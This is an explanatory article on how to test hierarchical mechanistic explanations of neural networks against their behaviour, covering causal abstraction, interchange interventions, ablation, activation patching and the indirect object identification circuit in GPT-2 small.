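# Testing hierarchical mechanistic explanations of neural networks against observed behaviour

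## What a hierarchical explanation of a neural network claims

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network turns its input into its output. Engineers choose the network's architecture and training procedure. Training then sets the weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine what the network does. Nobody writes down the method those weights carry out, so researchers try to recover it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, count a study as mechanistic only if it examines the network's internals and backs its causal claims with interventions, which are changes a researcher makes inside the running network to observe the effect on its output.

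A hierarchical explanation describes a network as computing simple intermediate results first and combining them into later ones, and it assigns each result to particular parts of the network. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata et al., 2020) gives an example from InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs. One of its neurons responds to cars, and that neuron's weights favour wheels at the bottom of its patch of the image and windows at the top. Such an explanation makes separate claims about what the network computes, in what order and in which parts, and evidence for one claim is often not evidence for the others.

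### The parts of a network

A neural network is made of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. The numbers that a part of the network produces while processing an input are its activations. Activations change from input to input, but the network's weights stay fixed after training. The smallest part of InceptionV1 with its own activation is the neuron, which computes a weighted sum of activations from the previous layer and replaces a negative sum with zero.

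Most language models have a different architecture, the transformer. It splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, then looks up a list of numbers for each token, called its embedding. The layers that follow consist of components, which are any parts a researcher can intervene on. These include single neurons and two larger kinds of component. Attention heads move information from one token's position to another's, and MLP (multi-layer perceptron) blocks are small networks of neurons that transform the information at each position separately.

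The residual stream connects all of these. It is a running sum at each token position, and Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. A layer "reads" from the stream by multiplying it by a matrix and "writes" to it by adding a result. After three layers the stream holds

h₃ = h₀ + (a₁ + m₁) + (a₂ + m₂) + (a₃ + m₃)

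where h₀ is the embedding, a₁ is the total output of the attention heads in layer 1, m₁ is the output of the MLP block in layer 1, and so on. (The formula leaves out a rescaling step called layer normalisation.)

Because the residual stream is a sum, a researcher can remove or replace one head's contribution and then run the rest of the network. Adding to the stream erases nothing, so a result from layer 1 remains available in layer 20 unless a component cancels it. A component's depth is therefore poor evidence of which earlier results it uses. Many neurons also share the stream's dimensions. Elhage and colleagues point out that an MLP block typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. At that ratio, halfway through a 50-layer transformer, the neurons that have written to the stream outnumber its dimensions by a hundred to one.

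### Features and circuits

A single neuron can respond to several unrelated things. One neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, and Olah and colleagues ruled out that it was tracking something the three have in common. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic, and because of them often describe networks in terms of features instead. Olah and colleagues use "feature" to mean a direction in a layer's activations, which is a weighted combination of neurons (sometimes just one neuron) whose value tracks some property of the input, such as a curve at a given angle. Barez and colleagues' definition also requires the feature to causally affect what the network does about that property. The superposition hypothesis, a popular explanation of polysemantic neurons, is that a network stores more features than it has dimensions by letting them overlap. Barez and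 colleagues still class it as a hypothesis because polysemantic neurons can also arise when there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own.

A circuit is a subset of components and connections that a researcher claims produces a given behaviour. The curve circuit in InceptionV1 spans five early layers and about 50,000 parameters. Kästner and Crook, in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, recount how its discoverers started from neurons that respond to curves and followed the connections back towards the input. Simple edge filters feed rough line detectors, which feed detectors for lines and simpler curves, and these combine into the full curve detectors. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021), in *Curve Circuits*, then built a network from scratch on this plan. Its curve neurons responded to synthetic curves much as those in InceptionV1 do, across a range of radii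 and orientations.

That result shows that the described algorithm is enough to produce those responses, but not that InceptionV1 uses it. The researchers rely on the weights they read to support that second claim, and Olah and colleagues concede that they do not understand the role of many smaller weights.

The unit of description shouldn't be taken for granted either. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) argues that researchers tend to assume a behaviour is organised at whatever level their method happened to give promising results, and recommends checking the neighbouring levels. It cites a warning from neuroscience, where experimenters could still decode task variables from the population of prefrontal neurons after excluding the neurons individually selective for them. A search confined to selective neurons would have missed the information in the rest of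 the population.

### Two senses of "hierarchy"

In the curve circuit, the later result is made up of the earlier ones. Short lines are parts of a curve, curves are parts of a circle, and wheels and windows are parts of a car. This pattern suits image classifiers because objects in photographs consist of smaller visible parts.

"Hierarchy" can also mean order of computation. One result comes before another because the later calculation takes it as an input, whether or not it is a part of anything. InceptionV1, for example, keeps separate pathways for left-facing and right-facing dog heads over three layers, each inhibiting the other, and then combines them in neurons that respond to either. A left-facing head is one of two cases of a dog's head, not a part of one. In language, the part-and-whole pattern is often missing. To choose between "is" and "are", a model might first locate the subject,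 then determine whether it is singular or plural, then pick the verb. The subject's number is used to pick the verb but is not a part of it.

A hierarchical explanation need only claim that a network computes one thing first and uses it to compute another. Some explanations also claim that the network builds wholes from parts, which takes different evidence to test. If a network assembles circles from curves, its circle detector should respond much more to curves arranged in a circle than to the same curves scattered. If a network determines whether the subject is singular or plural before it picks the verb, changing the activation that represents the subject's number should change the verb, but changing the activation that represents the verb should not change the number. Finding one feature in layer 3 and another in layer 9 does not establish either claim, since the network might compute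 both directly from the embedding.

### Levels of description

In this field, "higher" and "lower" can also refer to levels of description, which are unrelated to stages. The neuroscientist David Marr proposed in 1982 that any information-processing system can be described at three levels. *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) explains them with a cash register. Its task is addition. Its algorithm might be the schoolbook one, which adds decimal digits from the right and carries when a sum reaches ten, or it might work in binary. Gears or a silicon chip might carry out the steps.

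The table below applies the same scheme to a language model. Its descriptions adapt an example from He and colleagues, and its questions come from *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025).

| Level | Question | The same model, described at that level |
|---|---|---|
| Task (Marr's "computational" level) | What problem does the system solve? | It completes sentences grammatically. |
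| Algorithm | Which representations and steps does it use? | It locates the subject, determines its number and picks a verb to match. |
| Components (Marr's "implementation" level) | What physically carries out the steps? | A particular set of neurons encodes the subject's number. |

All three descriptions can be true of the same network, but none of them implies the others. Ku and colleagues use bird flight as an analogy. The same aerodynamics governs every species, but species differ in how they flap and soar. A lower-level finding does not establish a higher-level description either. For example, a researcher who finds neurons that encode the subject's number has not yet shown that the choice of verb depends on them.

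### What the network computes, and where

A hierarchical explanation makes its main claim at the level of the algorithm and ties it to components. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, accordingly divide an explanation into a "what" and a "where". The "what" is a high-level algorithm, a small program with named variables and rules that link them. The "where" is its place in the network, and it includes a mapping, the claim about which activations hold which variable. (Kästner and Crook, who write as philosophers of science, call the corresponding activities decomposition and localisation.)

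Méloux and colleagues illustrate this with a network that recognises rectangles. Some of its modules detect edges, others detect right angles, and a final component applies a logical AND to confirm that there are four right angles. The mapping has to link activations to the algorithm's variables, for instance by treating an activation above 0.5 in a certain neuron as "right angle here" and a lower one as its absence. The two descriptions then have to agree at each step. Translating the activations into variables and applying the algorithm's rule must give the same result as letting the network compute its next activations and translating those. Causal abstraction extends this requirement to interventions.

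Either half of the explanation can be wrong while the other is right. The network may check for four right angles, but use different neurons from the ones the researcher named. Or the named neurons may affect the output for another reason, such as responding to any closed outline.

### Two routes to an explanation

Researchers can start with where a network computes something or with what it computes. Those who start with the "where" look for a circuit and then interpret it. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) illustrates their usual workflow with a study by Hanna, Liu and Variengien of GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model. Given "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", the model continues with a two-digit number greater than 17. The researchers first collected sentences that show this behaviour, along with a second set in which the starting year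 ends in 01 and so gives no reason to prefer one ending over another. The next step is to choose whether to study whole attention heads and MLP blocks or single neurons, and whether to treat token positions together or separately. Hanna and his co-authors traced the comparison to MLP blocks in late layers, and found earlier components, including attention heads, that identify the year. They then interpreted what each group does.

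Researchers who work this way repeat the cycle, with a slightly different dataset or granularity, until they are satisfied with the explanation. This is a reasonable way to develop a hypothesis, but stopping at that point is worrying because the researcher's satisfaction doesn't test the explanation.

Researchers who begin with the "what" propose a candidate algorithm and search the activations for its variables. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) writes that this approach "identifies network components for given roles", whereas the circuit-first approach "identifies the roles of network components". Its weak point is choosing which algorithms to test. Méloux and colleagues know of no systematic method for this, and Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, add that for complex tasks it is often unclear how to formulate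 a plausible candidate. Predicting the next word of ordinary text is one such task, and starting from a circuit does not help much there either, since the search may return the entire network.

Researchers can start from a circuit and interpret it by hand after seeing the data, or they can start from an algorithm and look for it in the network. The second approach can find only algorithms that someone thought to look for. With either approach, incompatible explanations can satisfy the same criteria equally well, which is called non-identifiability.

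### Same answers, different methods

It might seem that a network's outputs would at least decide between two fully specified algorithms. They need not. Sun and Toneva use the task of checking whether a list of n numbers, each between 1 and n, contains every number exactly once. Here are two programs that do it:

```python
def by_sorting(xs, n):
    ordered = sorted(xs)
    return ordered == list(range(1, n + 1))

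def by_counting(xs, n):
    distinct = len(set(xs))
    return distinct == n
```

With n = 3, the first program sorts the list [3, 1, 2] into [1, 2, 3], which matches the numbers 1 to 3, so it returns true. The second counts three distinct numbers and also returns true. For [1, 2, 2], the sorted list does not match and there are only two distinct numbers, so both return false. The programs agree on every list of n whole numbers between 1 and n, because n distinct numbers in that range must include each one exactly once. With n = 10 there are ten billion possible lists. Someone who had watched a network answer all of them correctly would still not know whether it sorts or counts.

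Sun and Toneva built this situation in transformers. They wrote six solutions for n = 10, four based on sorting and two on counting, hard-coded each into a transformer and generated 100 variants of each. All 600 models scored above 96% accuracy, so activations were a better guide than accuracy to which method a model used. On a measure of whether two groups of models have interchangeable activations, up to a linear transformation, the sorting solutions averaged 0.43 among themselves and 0.01 against the counting solutions. The researchers already knew which method each model used because they had hard-coded it.

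Trained models can also use different circuits for the same task. One such task is to complete "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to" with "Mary". Earlier studies that Sun and Toneva cite found one circuit for this task in the small and medium versions of GPT-2, and a different one in the Pythia family of language models, where it was consistent across sizes.

### What counts as observed behaviour

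Testing an explanation against behaviour can mean three things, and the two programs show how much these tests differ in strength. Outputs on ordinary inputs, like those the researcher used to find the explanation, are the weakest evidence, since the two programs agree on all of them.

New inputs can do better at telling the two programs apart. The list [1, 2, 7] with n = 3 breaks the rule that no number exceeds n. Sorting returns false for this list, but counting returns true because the three numbers are distinct. Kästner and Crook describe how the discoverers of the curve circuit used new inputs in the same way. Tests with photographs had not ruled out that the "curve" neurons respond only to a limited set of curved objects. The neurons also responded to synthetic curves, whatever their colour or fill, which counted against this possibility. But a new input helps only if the rival explanations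 make different predictions about it, and sometimes there is no such input. For example, the vocabulary of Sun and Toneva's transformers consists of the numbers from 1 to 10, so they cannot take 11 as an input.

The remaining evidence is the network's output under intervention. If we run the counting program on [1, 2, 2] and set `distinct` to 3 before its last line, it returns true even though the list has a repeated number. The sorting program has no such variable. In a network, the matching experiment changes the activation that holds the count, according to the counting explanation, and checks whether the answer flips. Similarly, Olah and colleagues hold that anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what will change when they edit its weights.

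## Writing the explanation so that a test can refute it

A researcher can test the counting explanation by changing the activation that holds a count, but only after stating which activation that is and what the answer should become. The hierarchical equality task, which psychologists use to study reasoning about relations, is small enough to show all the preparation this takes. The input is four items, a, b, c and d, and the correct answer is true when "a equals b" and "c equals d" are both true or both false. For example, the answer is true for (A, A, B, B) and (A, B, C, D), but false for (A, B, C, C).

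### The behaviour, the inputs and the output measure

In *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) trained a three-layer network on this task, representing each item by a random vector. The network achieved perfect accuracy, even on vectors that were not in its training data.

The behaviour to explain is the network's answer, but the researcher must also choose the distribution of inputs. Suppose each item is drawn independently from a pool of 100 symbols. Two items then match 1% of the time, so in nearly every input neither pair matches, and the right answer is "true" for 98% of inputs. The explanation that the network always answers "true" would score 98%. If the left and right pairs each match half the time, independently of each other, the same explanation would score 50%.

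The choice of output measure also matters, because counting flipped answers misses any effect too small to flip one, while measuring probabilities picks up effects that may never reach the answer. *What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) uses both kinds of measure to study whether a language model reuses the computation behind its answer when it explains that answer. One measure is the shift in next-token probabilities at a chosen position. The other is based on the explanation the model writes, which can stay exactly the same after an intervention. Eftekharizadeh decided in advance which measure to read first, and did not let a good result on one offset a bad result on the other.

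### The algorithm as a causal model

The natural explanation of the equality network has two stages:

```python
def same_relation(a, b, c, d):
    left = a == b
    right = c == d
    return left == right
```

This program is a causal model with seven variables: the four items, `left`, `right` and the answer. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, define a causal model as a set of variables, the values each can take, and a mechanism for each variable, a function that sets its value from the values of the others. An intervention replaces a variable's mechanism with a fixed value. On (A, A, B, C), `left` is true and `right` is false, so the answer is false. Setting `left` to false makes the answer true.

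A phrase like "the network compares the pairs" doesn't predict what the network will output when `left` is made false on (A, A, B, C), because that never happens in an ordinary run. The program does predict an output, and the network's actual output can differ from it.

### The mapping and the unit of explanation

The mapping gives each variable its own activations and may leave some activations unassigned. To illustrate, Geiger and Ibeling's team set the weights of a small equality network by hand. Four neurons in its first hidden layer depend only on a and b, and four others depend only on c and d. The mapping assigns `left` to the a-and-b neurons, and a pattern of activations there means "true" if the network produces it on inputs where a equals b. If the network also produces that pattern on an input where a doesn't equal b, the pattern has no single translation, which shows that the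 explanation is wrong without any intervention.

The mapping also commits the researcher to a unit of explanation, such as the neuron, the attention head or the circuit. Geiger and colleagues regard this choice too as a hypothesis that experiments can falsify. An example from the 2023 study by Geiger and colleagues shows how much depends on it. A network takes two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1, and computes logical AND with two neurons:

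h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂

h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

The network answers "true" when h₁ + h₂ exceeds 1.8, which happens only for (1, 1). Suppose the explanation is that h₁ holds x₁ and h₂ holds x₂. We run the network on (0, 1) and replace h₁ with its value from a run on (1, 1), which is 0.60. If the explanation is right, both inputs now count as 1 and the network should answer "true". But h₂ is still 0.94, so the sum is 1.54 and the network answers "false".

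The algorithm is fine here, but it fails the test when the units are neurons because the neurons hold the two inputs rotated by 20 degrees. If we undo the rotation, swap the number that stands for x₁ and rotate back, the network answers "true" as predicted, so the same algorithm passes when the units are directions. Searching for such directions automatically raises other problems.

Directions are not always the better choice. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* cites Bau and colleagues, who found single interpretable units that changed a network's behaviour when manipulated. It also cites circuit studies in which the algorithm stayed fairly constant across training and model size while the components carrying it out changed. In such cases, a claim about particular heads could fail while a claim about the algorithm survived. A failed test therefore counts against the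 algorithm, mapping and unit taken together, so the researcher needs to write down all three before the test.

### Causal abstraction

Causal abstraction is the condition that the algorithm and the network have to meet under the mapping. Write L for the network, H for the algorithm, x for an input, i for an intervention on the network, and τ for the mapping's translation from activations to values. Geiger and colleagues call H a constructive abstraction of L if, for every input and every intervention that the mapping covers,

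τ(Lᵢ(x)) = H_τ(i)(τ(x))

On the left, we run the network with the intervention and then translate the result. On the right, we translate the input and the intervention first and then run the algorithm. Both sides must give the same values. For example, take the equality network on (A, A, B, C) and replace the activations assigned to `left` with those from a run in which a and b differ. The algorithm returns true when `left` is set to false, so the network must also output "true".

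The hand-built network has only three possible items, so a computer can check every case. There are 81 inputs, 6,561 pairs of a base and a donor input, and 531,441 ways to combine a base with separate donors for `left` and `right`. Geiger and colleagues supply code that confirms the condition in every case.

Trained networks rarely meet the condition exactly on a complex task, so researchers usually use a graded version. They choose a measure of similarity between the two results, a probability distribution over interventions, and a statistic such as the average. If the resulting number is above a cutoff, the algorithm counts as an approximate abstraction. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the special case that scores each intervention 1 if the outputs match and 0 if they don't, then averages the scores. The theory does not specify a cutoff, and the number also depends on the choice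 of interventions.

### Checking the steps as well as the output

The full definition of causal abstraction compares all of the algorithm's variables, but IIA compares only outputs. Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025) object in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* that comparing only outputs doesn't directly check whether the intermediate results match. They propose four axioms, adapted from a method for analysing computer programs. The researcher divides the network and the explanation into the same number of steps and provides translations from activations to symbols and back. Each axiom has an error rate, ε, the share of inputs on which it fails.

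| | One step by itself | Every step up to this point |
|---|---|---|
| **Intermediate results agree** | *Component equivalence*: applying the explanation's step to the network's translated activations gives the network's next translated activations | *Prefix equivalence*: running the explanation from the input gives the network's translated activations at this point |
| **Output survives replacement** | *Component replaceability*: the network gives the same output with the explanation's step in place of its own | *Prefix replaceability*: the network gives the same output with all of the explanation's steps so far in place of its own |

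The right-hand column is not redundant, because small errors in single steps can add up.

Palumbo and colleagues applied the axioms to a two-layer transformer they had trained on 2-SAT. The task is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to the variables in a formula satisfies a list of two-part conditions such as "x₀ or not x₁". Their formulas had ten conditions and up to five variables, and the network was 99.76% accurate. In their explanation, the first layer parses the formula into conditions, 34 neurons in the second layer respond to formulas that particular assignments satisfy, and the network outputs "satisfiable" if any of those neurons is active.

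The researchers wrote two versions of the middle step. In the simple version, each neuron becomes active if any assignment on its list satisfies the formula. The complex version uses decision trees, which allow some assignments to lower a neuron's activation. The simple version got the neurons' states wrong on 31% of formulas, and the decision trees on 18%. But when they substituted each version into the network, the simple one changed the final answer on 0.3% of formulas, and the decision trees on 1.3%. Someone who looked only at outputs would have preferred the version that describes the neurons less accurately.

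The error rates also depend heavily on how the researchers translate between activations and the explanation's terms. The parsing step matched on every test formula when they treated "x₀ or x₁" and "x₁ or x₀" as the same condition, but ε was 0.85 when they treated them as different. Ignoring order is reasonable because it makes little difference to the second layer. The translation back to activations is more worrying, because it sets active neurons to 2, well above the 0.5 that counts as active. Without this amplification, the decision-tree version changed 25% of the answers instead of 1.3%. Researchers should record such choices in the written explanation before the test, since they can turn a failure into a pass.

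### Rivals, and inputs that separate them

Geiger and colleagues write that testing the two-stage algorithm alone is insufficient, because many other algorithms also solve the equality task. Suppose the claim is that a site in the network, meaning a chosen set of activations, holds `left`. The site might instead hold only the item a, with the comparison made later, or the finished answer, or nothing the rest of the network uses. These four hypotheses predict the same outputs on ordinary inputs.

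The hypotheses predict different answers when we replace the site's activations with those from another input. We use (A, A, B, B) as the base input, for which the answer is true. The table gives the answer that each hypothesis predicts after the replacement.

| Donor input | Site holds `left` | Site holds a | Site holds the answer | Site holds nothing used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (C, D, E, E) | false | false | false | true |
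| (C, D, E, F) | false | false | true | true |
| (C, C, D, E) | true | false | false | true |

If the site holds a, for instance, patching from the donor (C, C, D, E) replaces A with C. The network then compares C with the base's b, which is A, and outputs "false" because they differ.

The donor (C, D, E, E) is a poor choice because it can rule out only the hypothesis that the network uses nothing stored at the site. Together, the other two donors give each hypothesis a different pair of predictions, so two trials would be enough to tell the hypotheses apart in a perfectly consistent network. Real networks are less consistent, so researchers run many replacements and report the share that match a prediction.

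Geiger and colleagues compared the two-stage algorithm with one rival, in which the network stores only the identity of the first item. In the first layer, the two-stage algorithm reached an IIA of 1.00 in the best setting, while the rival stayed between 0.49 and 0.52, about chance. These scores are the best of three runs on the same data the researchers used to find the mapping, so they are inflated for any hypothesis that fits at all, though the rival had the same advantage. By the third layer, the two-stage algorithm had also fallen to about 0.50. This would make sense if that layer already holds the finished answer, but the researchers did not test that hypothesis.

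Their experiment with BERT, an early language model from Google, shows why the "only the items" rival belongs on the list. They fine-tuned BERT to judge whether one sentence implies another, using pairs of sentences that differ in a single word. A site in the ninth layer seemed to hold whether one of the two words implies the other, as "dog" implies "mammal", with an IIA of 100%. But they could also split the site's activations into two parts, one for each word's identity, with an IIA of 97–98%. The site therefore held the two words rather than the relation between them. In the equality network, the same kind of split had an IIA of only about 50%, which is good evidence that the network stores the relation.

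The difficulty also arises in larger networks. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) discusses a machine translation example in which a model either tracks gender directly or uses profession as a proxy for it. Researchers can reproduce the evidence for either explanation. To decide between them, they have to test the model on unfamiliar inputs for which the two explanations make different predictions.

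### Setting the pass mark first

The rival hypotheses also help to determine what score should count as a pass. Suppose half of the left pairs and half of the right pairs match, all independently, and the pool of items is large. If the site holds a, or the finished answer, or nothing the network uses, the network will give the answer predicted by the `left` hypothesis in about half of all replacements, so a score of 60% is weak support. If four-fifths of the donors shared the base's value of `left`, a site that holds nothing the network uses would score 80%.

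*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026), a study of small transformers, gives the main reason for setting a numerical threshold before the analysis: a claim that misses it has failed in a specific way, and its supporters cannot quietly replace it with a weaker claim that happens to fit the data. The paper attributes three of its most useful results to thresholds fixed in advance. One was the finding that a common method for estimating the effects of interventions gave estimates that ran opposite to the measured effects near the end of training.

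*Natural Ungrokking* (2026), a study of which rules survive in a model through pretraining, committed every prediction and threshold to version control before the relevant data existed or before anyone had read it. The study then marked each prediction as passed, failed or unscoreable, and never changed an unscoreable one to a pass or a fail. For each of seven groups of predictions, it had also named in advance results that would refute the group, and such results occurred for two of the seven. Three further training runs remain unexamined so that they can be used for replication.

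Researchers can still explore, provided they keep the final test separate. Eftekharizadeh divided the test questions into a development set for building the methods, a selection set for settling choices such as the site, and a test set that could be analysed only once. A new method could follow a failure on the development set but not one on the test set. Eftekharizadeh did not choose the site by where the intervention worked best, because reporting success at a layer picked for its success would present a search as a test. One of four models met the preset criterion, on one measure, but the intervention and its control had changed the activations by unequal amounts. Eftekharizadeh reported both the pass and this flaw, and did not change the criterion.

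Eftekharizadeh reads a failed test only as "not established" for the site and method tested. That seems right for a claim that the network uses some information somewhere. But if a claim names the algorithm, the site and the expected answers, a clear mismatch with those answers refutes it as written, although the algorithm may still hold under another mapping.

### A looser claim: four stages of inference

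Many influential explanations of language models are much less specific than this. *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark, 2024), for example, proposed that language models process text in four stages across their layers.

| Stage | Proposed work | Evidence other than deleting or swapping layers |
|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | Joins pieces of words and names into whole units | Early attention heads attend more to the previous five tokens |
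| Feature engineering | Builds features of meaning from context | Earlier studies locate many such features here, while the model makes little progress towards a prediction |
| Prediction ensembling | Turns features into candidate next tokens, with many components "voting" | Neurons that raise the probability of particular tokens appear from about halfway |
| Residual sharpening | Removes leftover features and adjusts confidence | Neurons that lower the probability of particular tokens outnumber those that raise it |

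Lad and colleagues began with experiments on GPT-2 and Pythia models, all small by current standards. They deleted one layer at a time, or swapped two neighbouring layers, and compared the model's predictions with the originals. Models kept 72–95% of their accuracy. Deleting or swapping the first layer ruined the predictions, as did swapping the last two layers in Pythia, though not in GPT-2. The middle layers tolerated both changes, and swapping did less harm than deleting. The version published at NeurIPS in 2025, *Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, kept the four stages and described this pattern of sensitivity as the motivation for them.

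The account implies that the earliest and latest layers do work no other layer can replace, and that no single "voter" in the middle is essential. These experiments bear on both implications, but they aren't an independent test of either, because the researchers proposed the stages after seeing the results. The experiments also don't test what each stage computes, or whether any stage uses the results of the one before. For example, the damage from deleting the first layer need not come from a failure to join words. Lad and colleagues themselves regard that layer as an extension of the embedding, and deleting it gives every later layer input unlike any it received in training.

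The robustness of the middle layers is ambiguous too. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that neighbouring layers systematically counteract each other's contributions in five of seven major open models. If so, deleting a layer also changes what the next layer corrects, so a small overall effect doesn't show that the deleted layer did little.

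Lad and colleagues call their evidence tentative and say that the boundaries between stages are fuzzy and that stages can overlap. These caveats are honest, but they make the account hard to refute. Swapping two layers within a stage doesn't test the order of the stages, and without fixed boundaries nobody can predict which swaps should do the most harm. Their prediction about early attention heads is easier to test. They reasoned that if early layers join nearby tokens, the heads in those layers should attend more to nearby tokens, and their measurements then showed this pattern.

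Later work has made the explanation of detokenization much more precise. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2025) studis the weights of GPT-2's first attention layer without running the model. GPT-2 splits "sapiens" into "sap" and "iens". For the token "iens", the weights of one head rank "sap" first among the 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary and "Al", as in "Aliens", second. Other parts of the weights favour nearby positions. This explains how the model could find the pieces of a word, but not how it avoids joining words that are already whole.

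Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, specified the intermediate result itself. They split words that Llama 2 7B normally receives as one token, so that the activation for the intact word shows what successful joining should produce. They then paired words that share an ending, such as "po|or" and "err|or". Replacing the second attention layer's output in the "error" run with its output from the "poor" run moved the final representation 53% of the way towards "poor", averaged over such pairs. For pairs that share a beginning, such as "fo|lder" and "fo|od", the same replacement moved it 1% of the way, and replacing that layer's MLP output moved it 53%. So attention carries information about the earlier piece, and the MLP combines it with the later one.

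Busigin and Pinter found the same division of labour in all twelve models they tested, but the depth varied. Models that encode the relative positions of tokens by rotation finished most of the joining within one to five layers, while models with learned absolute positions took five to ten. The method needs words that also exist as single tokens, so it cannot test the rare words and names for which joining probably matters most. The model's top next-token prediction matched its prediction for the intact word 78% of the time for the best-joined fifth of words, against 24% for the worst-joined fifth. Successful joining was therefore associated with normal output, but whether a separate feature-engineering stage takes the joined words as input remains untested.

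## Removing or replacing parts of the network

An explanation that assigns work to particular components implies that the behaviour depends on them. To check this, a researcher can remove those components, or remove everything else, and observe what the network does. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, trace the reasoning to the philosopher David Lewis. On his account, one event depends causally on another if it happens when the other does and would not have happened otherwise. In a network the dependence is usually a matter of degree, so researchers measure a component's indirect effect:

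IE = m(x) − m(x, with z set to z′)

Here m is the output measure, x is the input, z is the component's activation and z′ is its replacement. If the right answer scores 5 in an ordinary run and 2 after the replacement, the indirect effect is 3. A different z′ might have given an effect of 1 or 4, so the result depends on the choice of replacement.

### What to put in a component's place

Removing a component means replacing its activation with other numbers, since later components still need an input. Zero ablation uses zeros. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) found in *Interpretability in the Wild* that this gave noisy results, perhaps because zero is an arbitrary value and later components rely on the average activation as a constant.

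Mean ablation replaces a component's activation with its average over a set of inputs. This erases whatever varies across the set and keeps whatever is constant. If a head outputs a name on every input but the name varies, the average no longer identifies the name but still indicates that a name comes next. Resampling ablation instead uses the component's activation from a single donor input.

Suppose an activation is 4 on half of all inputs and 6 on the other half. Replacing it with zero or with its mean, 5, gives it a value it never takes. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* credits Chan and colleagues with the objection that zeros and means both take a network too far from activations it could really have. Resampling is better because it supplies a 4 or a 6, but that value may still not fit the other activations in the run.

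### Necessity and sufficiency

Resampling, also called activation patching, can run in two directions. Both use a clean input, which produces the behaviour, and a similar corrupted input, which lacks the detail that prompts it. Noising runs the network on the clean input and patches in an activation from the corrupted one. Denoising does the reverse. Noising tests whether a component is necessary for the behaviour, and denoising tests whether restoring the component is sufficient (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak et al., 2026, *Slaying the Hydra*).

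The two can disagree completely. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) illustrates this with a component C that combines A and B, which are both 1 on the clean input and 0 on the corrupted one.

| | Noising A alone | Denoising A alone |
|---|---|---|
| C = A AND B | C changes from 1 to 0 | C stays at 0 |
| C = A OR B | C stays at 1 | C changes from 0 to 1 |

Noising components one at a time will miss two components, A and B, if either alone can produce the behaviour, and denoising components one at a time will miss them if the behaviour needs both.

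The same logic applies to whole circuits. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, distinguish four experiments:

| Input | Intervention | Result if the circuit is right | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Ablate the circuit | Behaviour disappears | Necessity |
| Clean | Ablate everything else | Behaviour survives | Sufficiency |
| Corrupted | Restore the circuit | Behaviour returns | Sufficiency |
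| Corrupted | Restore everything else | Behaviour stays absent | Necessity |

Of the two sufficiency tests, ablating every connection outside the circuit on a clean input is the stricter. When researchers instead restore the circuit's activations on a corrupted input, the restored information can also travel through connections outside the circuit.

### Path patching

Replacing a head's output changes the input to every later component, so its effect may reach the answer by many routes. Wang and colleagues devised path patching to isolate the direct route from a head h to a later component r:

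1. Run the network on the base input and on the donor input, and record the activations.
2. Run the base input again with h at its donor value and all other heads frozen at their base values. Record the input that r now receives.
3. Run the base input once more, replacing only that input to r, and let everything after r recompute.

The change in the final output measures how much h affects that output through r. Freezing the other heads in the second step rules out routes through them, but the MLP blocks still recompute their outputs, so "direct" here includes routes through MLPs.

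### The indirect object circuit in GPT-2 small

Wang and colleagues used this method on the name-completion task mentioned earlier, which they call indirect object identification (IOI). Their example is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". A simple algorithm solves the task by finding the names, discarding the one that occurs twice and outputting the other.

Their output measure was the difference between the logits of the two names. A logit is the score a model gives a token before it converts scores to probabilities. GPT-2 small averaged a difference of 3.56 in favour of the right name, or odds of about 35 to 1, and it scored that name higher in 99.3% of 100,000 sentences. For donors and averages, the researchers used the same 15 sentence templates with three unrelated names. These sentences keep the grammar but lack the repetition that identifies the answer.

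They worked backwards from the output. Path patching first identified the heads that directly affect the two names' logits, then the heads that affect those, and so on. The resulting circuit has 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, in seven groups. In the order in which information flows through the example sentence, they are:

| Group | Heads | Proposed role |
|---|---|---|
| Previous Token | 2 | Copy information about the first "John" to the next word, "went" |
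| Duplicate Token | 3 | At the second "John", attend to the first and signal its position |
| Induction | 4 | At the second "John", attend to "went" and give the same signal by another route |
| S-Inhibition | 4 | At the last word, attend to the second "John" and reduce later attention to that name |
| Name Mover | 3 | At the last word, attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative Name Mover | 2 | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
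| Backup Name Mover | 8 | Copy the name when the Name Movers are missing |

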